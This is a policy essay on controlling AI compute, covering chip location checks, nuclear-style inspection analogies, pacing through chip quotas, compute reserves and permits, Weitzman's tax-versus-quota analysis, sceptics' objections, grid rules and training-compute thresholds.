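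Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out another gap in the House bill: it calls for "periodic" audits, which a buyer might see coming. An owner with warning could bring in borrowed chips for the count or move suspicious ones out. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but is right about nuclear inspections, where the IAEA relies partly on unannounced and short-notice visits. The Commerce Department could close this gap in the bill when it writes the detailed rules.

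Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027. Owners would need a licence to operate advanced chips, and the chips would check for the licence before connecting. Nuclear inspectors have no equivalent, because nobody can disable stolen plutonium remotely.

### The plans of 1946

The first American plan for controlling atomic energy went much further than inspection. In early 1946, advisers led by David Lilienthal, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, drafted it for a State Department committee chaired by Dean Acheson. They thought inspection would fail if nations kept running their own uranium mines and enrichment plants. The same plant could make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so inspectors would constantly have to guess at a government's intentions, and that government would have strong reasons to mislead them.

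The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could produce material for a bomb. Nations would keep only the safer activities, such as research with small reactors. If inspectors found a country secretly mining uranium, they would not need to ask why, because the mine itself would break the rules. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil.

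Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added sure punishment for violators and insisted that no country be able to veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing weapons first.

Neither side would take the first risk. The Soviet Union expected America's friends to control the authority, did not want foreigners inspecting its territory, and was already working on a bomb. The United States would not give up its monopoly in return for a promise. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb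 in 1949.

The advisers' doubt about inspection applies even more strongly to chips. Inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, and power stations don't need 90% enrichment. But the same chip can run a hospital's software and train a dangerous model on the same day, without any physical change.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement closer to the plans of 1946 than to today's safeguards. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that AI much smarter than humans would probably wipe humanity out. Their agreement, which they have since revised, would halt progress towards such systems until researchers know how to build them safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

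The United States and China would lead the agreement and, at first, govern it alone through an executive council. The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would be unrestricted. These limits are very low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so nobody could legally train an equally capable model from scratch with the same methods. People could still use existing models.

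Under a separate hardware threshold, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s take nearly three weeks to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24, so a small laboratory outside the system could do little harm by training alone.

Governments would first have to find the chips by combining sales records, mandatory reporting, data on electricity use, tips from whistleblowers, surprise inspections and intelligence work. They would then gather the chips into monitored sites and track every new chip from the factory. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The United States and China would each do their own checks, so neither would have to rely on a common agency. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, since progress there could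 make the limits on compute useless.

Under these rules the significant quantity shrinks from 8,000 H100s to about 80, the number that could reach 10^24 operations in a year. About 200,000 such quantities of compute were in operation at the end of 2025. The IAEA already has more than 200,000 significant quantities of nuclear material under safeguards, so this number is not impossible. But most of that material is plutonium inside spent fuel, which stays in pools and casks for years, while chips run day and night and the world's stock of them tripled in 2025.

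Enforcement against outsiders would begin with export controls, economic sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, members would disrupt the forbidden project. This might work against a small country that the United States and China both opposed. If one of the two broke the agreement, the other could do little except leave or attempt sabotage, so a major power could escape punishment, much as Baruch feared it would if it kept its veto.

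Agreeing on the order of concessions is also as hard as it was in 1946. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI, and that the political will for the agreement does not exist. They suggest building it in stages. They also warn against the United States pausing alone, estimating that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

The paper's proposal would do more than any other in this family to slow dangerous development. It would also give two governments great power over who may do advanced computing. The paper accepts that this creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but considers the risk smaller than on the present course.

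### Civilian chips and commercial secrets

Many people who would accept inspectors at a uranium plant object to them in data centres. Banks, hospitals and search engines depend on AI chips, and cloud companies promise to keep customers' data private. An AI developer's training methods are among its most valuable secrets, and an inspector from a rival country could learn a lot from watching them in use.

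Supporters reply that a location check does not reveal what a chip is computing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that chips already report their temperature and power use, so software could add location to the same data. The draft of the Chip Security Act discussed in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* excludes consumer hardware and bars features that could disable a chip without due process. Since five companies own most of the world's AI compute, inspectors could account for much of it without visiting ordinary businesses.

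This is a good answer for registers and location checks, but the draft agreement also requires inspectors to know what the chips are doing. One proposal is to look only at outward signs such as network traffic. When a developer trains a large model, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, whereas a company serving users can answer most requests on a few chips each. Newer training methods make the two harder to tell apart, because the model spends much of its training writing practice answers, which looks much like serving users.

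Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar conflict between inspection and secrecy. Companies that enrich uranium in centrifuges guard the design for commercial reasons and because it would help someone build a bomb. Between 1980 and 1983, six governments negotiated a compromise with the IAEA and its European counterpart. Inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls at short notice a limited number of times a year and examine the pipes for signs of illegal enrichment, but they do not see inside the centrifuges.

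So secrecy does not necessarily rule out inspection. But the six governments were on good terms, had only a handful of plants to cover, and knew what illegal piping would look like. American and Chinese negotiators would have to agree on what a forbidden training run looks like from the outside, even though developers change their training methods every few months.

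## The case for setting the pace of AI through the supply of chips

Some researchers have considered using the supply of chips to set the pace of AI, because a regulator who limits only the number of new chips does not need to know what anyone runs on them. A public body would decide how many new chips reach the market, much as OPEC adjusts its members' oil output or a central bank adjusts the money supply. It could release fewer chips when AI was improving faster than safety research, and more when the danger seemed smaller.

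Sastry and colleagues set out the idea of pacing AI through the supply of chips in 2024. They say a government might want to slow AI development because developers may be unable to protect their models from theft, safety research may fall behind, or society may need longer to prepare. They describe a production quota and a compute reserve, list the drawbacks of each and endorse neither. The University of Cambridge, where several of them work, reported that they considered their suggestions "exploratory".

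By 2026 the idea of choosing how fast AI advances was known as pacing, and it had supporters inside the industry. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes pacing from a pause, because a government that paces AI picks a speed and can raise it again later. Leicht adds that nobody has settled how to do this.

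### A quota on chip production

The simplest tool is a legal limit on how much AI compute manufacturers may produce each year, which would slow the growth of total compute.

Sastry and colleagues argue that fewer chips would mean higher prices, which would hurt buyers who already struggle to afford compute. They add that the government would have no say over who got the chips, beyond pricing some buyers out.

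Chipmakers would probably fight the quota. Producers often like limits on output, which let them charge more for each item, but the leading chip companies face little competition and can already set high prices. Sastry and colleagues think a further cut in output would probably lower these companies' profits.

A quota would also discourage investment, because a company that isn't allowed to sell more chips has little reason to build another factory. If the government later lifted the limit, output might not rise for several years. The government could therefore cut supply faster than it could raise it, which is awkward if the aim is to adjust the pace in both directions.

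Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a more detailed quota in 2025. The main chipmaking countries would agree on limits, perhaps through a "Chip Producers Alliance", and divide them among their manufacturers. Each manufacturer would record every batch of wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips, in a tamper-proof ledger. Inspectors would check the ledger against the factory's output and shipments. A company that cheated could lose its licence or its access to lithography machines.

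Al Ramiah and colleagues cite three precedents with different purposes. OPEC restricts oil output mainly to raise its members' income, and members have often exceeded their quotas. Under the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, the US government paid farmers to grow less so that crop prices would recover. The closest match to a safety quota is the US Drug Enforcement Administration's yearly limit on the production of controlled medicines, based on forecasts of legitimate use.

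Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, by a psychiatrist who blogs about AI, defends chip rules by comparing them to the rules on controlled medicines, but admits that under those rules doctors and patients "suffer occasional crippling shortages". Drug regulators can estimate how many patients need a medicine, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how many chips the world needs.

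The United States once adopted a chip quota, though not to set the pace of AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped the amount of compute that most countries could import, and the Trump administration later withdrew the rule (CNAS 2025). The rule restricted who could get American chips but did not limit how many chips the world produced.

### The compute reserve

A compute reserve would limit access to chips without cutting production. One government, or several together, would buy most or all of the most advanced chips at the market price, so manufacturers would still have a reason to expand. Sastry and colleagues suggest that the United States could use the Defense Production Act, which lets it have its own orders filled first. The reserve would resell the chips, or rent out time on them, at whatever pace its managers thought safe. Unlike a quota, a reserve would let them turn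 away large buyers they had not vetted.

The managers might meet every six months to review how well developers had controlled the risks since the last release of chips. If AI seemed to be moving somewhat too fast, they could fill half of each order from the previous six months and hold the other half for at least six more. They could also announce which measures of safety they would review next, so that developers and governments knew what would earn another release.

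The chips need not sit idle in the meantime. Sastry and colleagues suggest renting them out for graphics, less risky AI projects or an international research project, which would recover some of the cost. However, renting them out for AI projects could speed up the work the reserve is meant to slow, even if nobody misuses the chips. For example, a developer could run its routine customer service on the reserve's chips and free its own for training.

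Sastry and colleagues warn that a reserve might give too much power to the governments or officials who run it, and they leave open whether anyone should have such power. A reserve would also need a lot of money at the start. Its purchases would probably raise chip prices, although such a large buyer might be able to bargain. The chips it held would lose value as better ones came out.

Proponents of a compute reserve point to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, OPEC and central banks as signs that it is feasible. The comparison with a central bank works better if the reserve rents out its chips, because a central bank can withdraw money as well as add it. A reserve cannot take back a chip it has sold, but it can refuse to renew a lease. Central bankers also have monthly inflation figures to guide them, whereas there is no equally accepted measure of how dangerous AI has become.

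### What happens when half the orders wait

The effect of filling half the orders depends on how many chips are already in use. Suppose customers have 10 million chips and order another 2 million every six months. If the reserve fills every order in full, they have 14 million after a year, an increase of 40%. If it fills only half of each order, they have 12 million, an increase of 20%, and the reserve holds the other 2 million.

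Now suppose the managers decide the danger has passed. Over the next six months they fill every new order and release the chips they have kept.

| Month | Millions in use, no reserve | Millions in use, with reserve | Millions held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 12 | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| 18 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

By month 18, customers have as many chips as they would have had without the reserve, but the number in use has grown by a third in the last six months instead of a seventh. The reserve delayed the growth and then squeezed it into a shorter period, which gives everyone less time to adapt. The managers could avoid this by releasing the held chips gradually over several years.

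The delay also reduces total computing by much less than half. If new chips arrive at the end of each six-month period, customers get 18 million chip-years of computing over the eighteen months without the reserve and 16.5 million with it (a chip-year is one chip running for a year). The difference is only 8% because most of the work runs on chips they already had.

Holding back a given share of new chips slows growth more when the stock is growing faster. The world's compute tripled in 2025. If half of that year's new chips had been held back, it would have doubled instead, and the reserve would have ended the year with the equivalent of nearly 7 million H100s. At $30,000 each, the price in Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), these would have cost about $200 billion. The actual cost would have been lower, since newer chips provide the same computing power for less money.

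A large stock of chips might be dangerous if limits on its use suddenly ended. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises this worry about Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 but keep adding chips. If the deal then collapsed, AI systems that do AI research could improve much faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that with ten times as much compute, such systems improve about five times as fast. Compute would grow a hundredfold by 2033, so a year's worth of improvement might take two weeks.

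By the same rule, a compute reserve would be much less dangerous. Releasing 2 million chips when 12 million are in use would speed up the process by about 11%. A reserve that always kept half of the new chips could never hold more chips than were in use. A sudden release could therefore at most double the compute in use, which would speed up the process by about 60%.

People could still find better algorithms under a quota or a reserve. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that compute limits alone would probably not slow that work dramatically.

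### Permits that companies can trade

A government can also set a total and let companies trade their shares of it, as the European Union does with carbon emissions. Bornstein and Bedi propose a version for AI, intended to reduce pollution and help academics and small companies rather than to slow AI down. Their scheme covers inference, which means running finished models for customers, but not training, because they fear that limiting training would harm research.

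Each company would receive free allowances every year according to a formula:

allowances = operations used × benchmark × assistance factor

The benchmark is the amount of power that a reasonably efficient company needs for each operation. The assistance factor lets the regulator favour some companies, such as those that use clean electricity. A company that needs 20% less power than the benchmark can do its usual work with 80% of its allowances and sell the rest to a less efficient competitor.

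Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company acting in its own interest would do less computing under this scheme. In their model, each extra operation improves performance by less than the one before, at a rate that depends on k. If each operation costs a, the company performs (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) operations. Allowances add a price b to each operation, which reduces the number to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). If k is 1 and the allowance costs as much as the operation, the company does 29% less computing.

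This proof takes the price of allowances as given, so it does not show that the industry's total would stay below any limit. The total could keep growing, because a company that doubled its operations would later receive twice as many free allowances, which gives it a reason to use more now. Bornstein and Bedi expect the regulator to tighten the benchmark over time, but this reduces the power allowed per operation, and a more efficient industry could do more computing with the same electricity.

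A safety cap would need to limit total compute and not rise just because companies wanted more. It would also have to cover training, since that is how developers create more capable models. Better algorithms would be a reason to lower the cap, whereas Bornstein and Bedi want to encourage efficiency and cite DeepSeek as a good example.

Trading also suits carbon better than compute. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but if a hospital sells its compute permits to a reckless developer, the danger grows even though the total stays the same. Williams argues more generally, in *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, that fixed quotas can work better than tradable ones when the goods they cover are not perfect substitutes. Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save permits for later years, which adds another risk if the permits cover training, because a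 developer could use them all on one enormous training run.

Plan A comes closer to a safety cap, because its limit would not rise with demand. Countries would let their total production of compute and robots grow no more than fourfold a year. Companies would trade permits under that limit, and the proceeds from the permits would fund a dividend to citizens. The limit is currently loose, since the world's compute has recently grown about 3.3 times a year. It would slow growth only if production could otherwise expand faster than fourfold a year, as Plan A predicts once AI systems run much of industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, discussed the plan in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise. The plan's authors give it odds of only 5–20%.

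### A quota or a tax

A government could tax chips instead of limiting their number, and let buyers decide how many to buy at the higher price. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman worked out when each approach is better.

If a government knew exactly how much buyers valued chips, it could get the same result with a tax or a quota. In practice it has to guess. Suppose it wants to limit sales to 5 million new chips a year and expects a tax of $20,000 per chip to do so. If buyers value chips more than it thought, they may pay the tax and buy 7 million. A quota would have held sales at 5 million, but it would have denied chips to people with valuable uses for them. The better choice depends on how much harm the extra 2 million chips would do.

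Weitzman turns this reasoning into a formula. He treats clean air, rather than pollution, as the good that a government wants, and one can treat chips kept off the market in the same way. The advantage of a tax over a quota is then approximately:

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

Here C″ is how quickly the cost of giving up another chip rises as the government withholds more of them. B″, a negative number, is how quickly the safety benefit of withholding another chip falls. The government's uncertainty about the cost is σ². A tax is better than a quota if Δ is positive and worse if Δ is negative.

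For example, suppose the government's estimate of a chip's value is typically wrong by $4,000, and each million chips withheld makes the next one $2,000 more costly to give up. If each million chips on the market makes the next one $6,000 more harmful, a quota is better than a tax by $8 billion. If each million makes the next one only $1,000 more harmful, a tax is better by $2 billion.

A quota is better than a price when going slightly over the limit would be very harmful. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight might bring disastrously few planes, so it is safer to order the flights directly. Many people who want to limit compute think AI has a similar threshold, beyond which humans could lose control of it. If they knew roughly where the threshold was, they would have a good reason to prefer a quota.

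Nobody knows how many chips it would take for AI compute to become dangerous. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 million and 200 million chips, each extra chip in that range adds about the same small chance of crossing it. The expected harm then rises in nearly a straight line, and Weitzman's formula favours a tax over a quota. The argument for a quota would be stronger if researchers could say where the threshold is.

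Weitzman also finds that the choice between a tax and a quota matters little when producers have a fixed capacity, because they make about the same amount either way. AI chip makers were close to this situation during the 2026 shortage that CNAS described. With buyers queuing for chips, a modest tax would have raised money without reducing sales. A tax would have slowed AI in the short run only if it was high enough to deter the buyers in the queue as well. A quota below the factories' capacity would have reduced sales at once.

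### Limits on use, and the problem of China

Several of the 2026 pacing proposals would limit how developers use the chips they have, without restricting the supply of chips. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that AI companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety work that they publish. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap research that makes AI more capable at 15% of a company's compute.

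Such a limit could work much faster than a limit on supply. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this research, so a 15% cap would cut it by about three quarters. In the earlier example, filling only half of all chip orders for a year left customers with just 14% fewer chips than they would otherwise have had. Larsen and Dean estimate that their cap, if it began in January 2027, would delay extremely rapid AI progress by about a year, which they think would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. The cap would also require auditors inside the companies who could tell one kind of research from another, which is harder than counting chips as they leave the factory.

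Both approaches need a government that wants to slow down. In September 2026 President Trump rejected the idea, saying that America had to stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that even the executive who had proposed pacing conceded that a verifiable limit on both countries might be impossible.

A limit on supply could begin without China's agreement. Huawei shipped only about 3% of the new computing power at the end of 2025, so the United States and its partners control most of the supply. But the limit would mainly slow their own companies, and their lead would shrink as Chinese chipmakers expanded. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get China to agree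 to a mutual slowdown. Sastry and colleagues suggest a more positive incentive, in which a compute reserve could attract countries by being the main or only source of advanced chips.

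## The case that compute is not a commodity of this kind

Plans to stockpile, inspect or ration compute are based on tools that governments and producers designed for other goods. Those tools suited the goods' properties. Oil keeps for decades in a cavern, for example, and inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is. Sceptics argue that compute has few of these properties, so the tools will not work on it in the same way.

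| Property | Oil | Uranium | Rare earths | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found or manufactured | Found | Found, then enriched | Found, then refined | Manufactured |
| Used up | When burned | Over several years in a reactor | No, but recyclers recover little | GPU-hours at once, chips over years |
| Keeps in storage | For decades | Almost indefinitely | For years | Chips lose value; GPU-hours don't keep |
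| Uniform units | Nearly, within a grade | Yes, at a given enrichment | Yes, for each metal and purity | No |
| Producers | Dozens of countries | About 15 countries mine it, fewer enrich it | China refines 80–90% | TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors |
| Substitutes | Few in the short run | Plutonium for bombs, other fuels for power | Some, usually worse | Better software, or more of the older chips |
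| Time to add supply | Months for a shale well, years for an offshore field | Often 10 years or more for a mine | Often 10 years or more for a mine | 2–5 years for a chip factory |
| Civilian use | Very wide | Narrow, mostly power stations | Wide | Very wide |

The rows on producers and on time to add supply support the case for controlling compute, since very few companies make advanced chips and newcomers need years to join them. The sceptics rely mainly on the other rows.

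### Five differences

Geology determines where oil and uranium lie, but any country that acquires the machines and the skill can make chips. A lead in chipmaking can therefore disappear. Production limits also work differently for chips. OPEC's members can later pump the oil they leave in the ground now, but a chip factory that stands idle for a year can't recover that year's output.

Chips also lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear, whereas oil burns just as well after twenty years in storage. An unused GPU-hour is lost immediately. *Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility* (2025) therefore proposes a market in which the price of compute depends on how many jobs are waiting and how many providers are available at that moment. A buffer stock would be impossible in such a market, because GPU-hours cannot be stored.

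One GPU-hour can differ greatly from another. Oil traders needed standard grades, such as Brent and West Texas Intermediate, before they could trade futures. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) points out that compute varies in many more ways. One customer needs an uninterrupted week, while another would accept older chips for more hours at a lower price, so sellers negotiate almost every deal separately. Even identical chips deliver different amounts of work if one overheats, breaks down or has slow connections to other chips. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own ratings of several chips with ratings based on the manufacturers' data sheets. The two differ by 74% for AMD's MI300X and by 31% for Huawei's Ascend 910B. The paper also identifies at least five competing meanings of "standard compute unit" and proposes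 its own.

This is partly a difference of degree. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, notes that crude oil also varies in quality and traders manage anyway. But a quota needs a more reliable unit than a market does, because a buyer who gets a poor GPU-hour can ask for a discount, while a regulator who underrates a chip by a third unknowingly raises the limit.

Better software can replace some hardware. To save oil, carmakers have to build a more efficient engine into each new car, but a better training method can work on millions of existing chips as soon as somebody publishes it. By most estimates, training efficiency improves severalfold a year, so a fixed limit on chips allows more capable models over time even if everyone obeys it.

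Finally, nearly all use of AI chips is harmless. A training run of 10^26 operations needs only about 0.05% of a year's GPU-hours, so a rule that covered all chips would cover about 2,000 other GPU-hours for every one in such a run. According to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, bombs and AI models both need scarce physical inputs, but AI has no equivalent of the sharp line between civil and military nuclear programmes. That line was never quite so sharp, as the American advisers of 1946 knew. Still, few businesses other than power companies ever needed enriched uranium, so strict controls inconvenienced few people.

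### Would the market move chips anyway?

*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats chips as ordinary capital goods, which move to wherever people can earn the most with them. It argues that banning chip sales to a country works like a large tax, and that people will smuggle chips as long as it is profitable. In the post's view, new factories will open too late to matter if AI advances quickly. If it advances slowly, the countries that use AI most widely will gain more than those that make the chips. The author adds in the comments that the long-term winners from oil were the countries that built industries with it, not the companies that pumped it.

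Several people replied that chips do not move so freely. One, who works on chip export policy, pointed out that sanctions did not stop Russia from selling oil but forced it to accept $15–20 a barrel less than the Brent price in 2024 and 2025. Export controls could likewise be worth having even if some chips got through. Erich Grunewald, another commenter, argued that oil has no equivalent of TSMC or ASML, and that advanced lithography is much harder to develop than anything in the oil business. The replies also mention SMEE, a Chinese company set up to build lithography machines, which still had almost no market share after 23 years.

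The author then conceded that controls on chip exports probably matter, even if policies on where to build factories don't. The author also accepted that chips are not interchangeable, because a buyer can't reliably check a finished chip for a hidden back door, so American and Chinese companies will trust different suppliers. This weakens the post's original argument, but it supports the other sceptics, who say that compute does not behave like a normal commodity.

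### The dark fibre of the 1990s

Another objection is that compute may not stay scarce. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid millions of miles of fibre-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to explode. Fierce Network's *Will data centers follow fiber as the new tech 'glut'?* reports that even the US Commerce Department said traffic would double every 100 days, which is more than twelvefold a year. Traffic grew far more slowly, and much of the cable lay unused, or "dark". Divergent Compute's *Dark Fiber, Again*, a newsletter that describes the same pattern in AI, says the equipment maker Lucent had lent its customers about $15 billion to buy its products, and many of them could not repay.

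Overbuilding can be reasonable, and many managers would rather risk a surplus than a shortage. Alderson's *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?* gives the example of a company that prepares for demand to grow 50-fold in three years. If demand grows only 40-fold, the company has 25% more capacity than it needs. If demand grows 60-fold, it has a sixth less than it needs, so its service slows and customers leave for competitors.

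The fibre eventually proved useful, because cable lasts for decades and new equipment at each end lets it carry far more data. Walsh (2026), in *The AI boom's infrastructure problem*, doubts that idle AI servers would prove useful later in the same way. A compute reserve that bought chips just before a crash would be left with ageing machines that few people wanted. A glut could also make AI less safe, since bankrupt cloud companies would sell their chips cheaply, and some buyers could then afford chips that had been too expensive for them.

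In 2026 there was little sign of a glut. CNAS found factories fully booked, and CEPA's *Compute AI Bubble or Bottleneck* calls compute the binding constraint on the most capable AI. Just before the telecoms crash, people believed that the internet was short of capacity too, but much of the cable laid by then had never carried traffic. Customers were paying more to use even old AI chips in 2026, which is better evidence of real demand than a forecast.

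### Objections to the nuclear model

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel". Its members could decide who got enriched uranium and plutonium because nobody could build a bomb without one of them. Horowitz and Kahn think AI has no such ingredient, since smugglers obtain chips and better algorithms reduce the need for them. They add that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

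The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more to the harms such a regime would cause. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that training gets cheaper every year, so a government that wanted to keep AI from spreading would need ever more intrusive surveillance. If the government succeeded, a few companies' models would run everywhere, and one flaw could expose everyone who used them. In a 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call export controls on chips "modest" but say they do little to keep dangerous capabilities from the public, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. They want governments to spend more on resilience, for instance by helping hospitals and power grid operators find flaws in their software and screening orders for synthetic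 DNA.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is strongest against the hope that chip controls will stop terrorists, who can download a finished model. It is weaker against attempts to slow the most advanced developers, who need enormous numbers of chips. A delay of a few months may also be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves suggest when discussing testing models before release.

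This case depends heavily on what one expects AI to become. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that if AI will soon be superintelligent, limiting who has it would look like an appealing and "possibly even a necessary" step. They also admit that some measures they favour, such as releasing models openly, might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Someone who thinks such a system is likely could therefore accept most of their reasoning and still want chip controls.

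Someone can reject nuclear-style agreements and still support controls on chips. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to cheat on any treaty and conclude that the United States should restrict its rivals' access to AI without seeking their cooperation. The nuclear comparison can also be useful even if chips don't closely resemble uranium. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that many use it to show what would not work for AI, or to get readers to take ambitious proposals seriously.

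### Why compute may be strategic all the same

IAPS replies to the sceptics that compute is scarce, controllable, concentrated and useful, as oil and steel production capacity were. At the time, Nvidia's best chip cost three times as much, after inflation, as its best chip five years earlier, and OpenAI was spending nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. IAPS also rejects some commentators' claim that export controls help China by forcing its engineers to be efficient. It argues that if having less compute were an advantage, countries would tax chip imports and companies would sell off their chips. Both are instead trying to get more.

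The comparison with steel addresses one of the five differences, which is that compute is manufactured. Steel is manufactured too, yet during the Second World War the US government divided the country's output among the armed forces and civilian industries. A government can therefore ration a manufactured good, at least while domestic factories make most of it and the public accepts wartime controls.

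But IAPS mainly shows that compute matters and that states can influence who gets it. This does not mean that a particular tool, such as stockpiling, would work for chips, even if they are as important as oil.

### Electricity as a closer comparison

Xing considers electricity the closest match for AI services. Storing electricity in bulk is expensive, and an AI company can't store its service at all. Supply of both grows slowly, while demand rises and falls through the day. *The AI Boom and Regulatory Compact Limits*, in Public Utilities Fortnightly, notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects people to buy intelligence by the meter.

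China already plans compute as a utility. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) lists a computing power network beside the water network and the power grid in the country's plans for 2026–2030. CGTN (2025) reported earlier that users should be able to draw on public computing power "much like plugging into an electrical grid" by 2028. The network would send work to underused data centres, according to DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan, so its purpose is to get more out of existing chips.

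Instead of keeping a 90-day stock of electricity, governments make sure that power companies have more generating capacity than they expect to need, license large plants and give grid operators rules for emergencies. The same approach to compute would mean keeping spare capacity in working data centres and giving hospitals and security teams priority during a crisis. The 2021 federal blueprint came close to this. Before getting a grid connection, the builder of a very large data centre might also have to say who will use it and show that it can shut down safely.

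Such a condition would matter because power connections are scarce. Data centres in Northern Virginia wait up to seven years for power, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. Some governments already set conditions. Van de Graaf reports that Singapore stopped approving data centres in 2019 and now allows only efficient ones. Quebec's public power company has a special rate for cryptocurrency mining, so it already asks some customers how they use their computers.

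American regulators are also writing rules for data centres, but only to keep the grid stable. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered mandatory reliability standards for them (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). In October federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centres bear more of the burden when power runs short (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*). In November PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, proposed reviewing requests to connect from big users and new power plants together in a single one-year process (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

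Prices could help manage demand for compute. *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* (2026) proposes charging more for compute in places where the grid or the chips are under strain, as many electricity markets do for power. Flexible jobs could then move elsewhere. But the price would cover only the short-run cost of using the machines, not the much larger cost of buying them. Regulators also couldn't use the price to determine whether a job was dangerous.

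The safety goals that the electricity model serves best are seeing who is building what and keeping capacity for defenders. But power use is an imperfect guide to what a developer is doing. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the 100,000 chips that could finish a run of 10^26 operations in a month need about 140 megawatts, which is hard for a power company to miss. The same run on 8,000 chips takes a year and needs about 11 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres use. Some developers also generate their own power, and customers can rent a data centre's chips from abroad, so grid rules would have to work alongside checks on who is renting the chips.

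## Does limiting compute limit dangerous AI?

Export licences, chip quotas and grid rules regulate compute, which is not dangerous in itself, so they make AI safer only if developers with less compute build less dangerous AI. For uranium, the link between quantity and danger is firm because a chain reaction needs a certain mass of material. Clever bomb designs need less, but there is a physical minimum, so the IAEA has hardly had to change its significant quantity.

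Nobody has found a minimum amount of compute that dangerous AI requires. The best-known threshold is 10^26 operations, which the Biden administration set in 2023 as a trigger for reporting. No known model had used that much compute in training, so the number was a guess about where new dangers might begin. California later used it in its AI safety law, SB 53.

### Strong models below the threshold

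On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some took far fewer, and the models below 10^26 included ones that advanced the state of the art, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). AI companies usually keep these figures secret, and outsiders had guessed too high. Four days earlier David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had put the leading models at around 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

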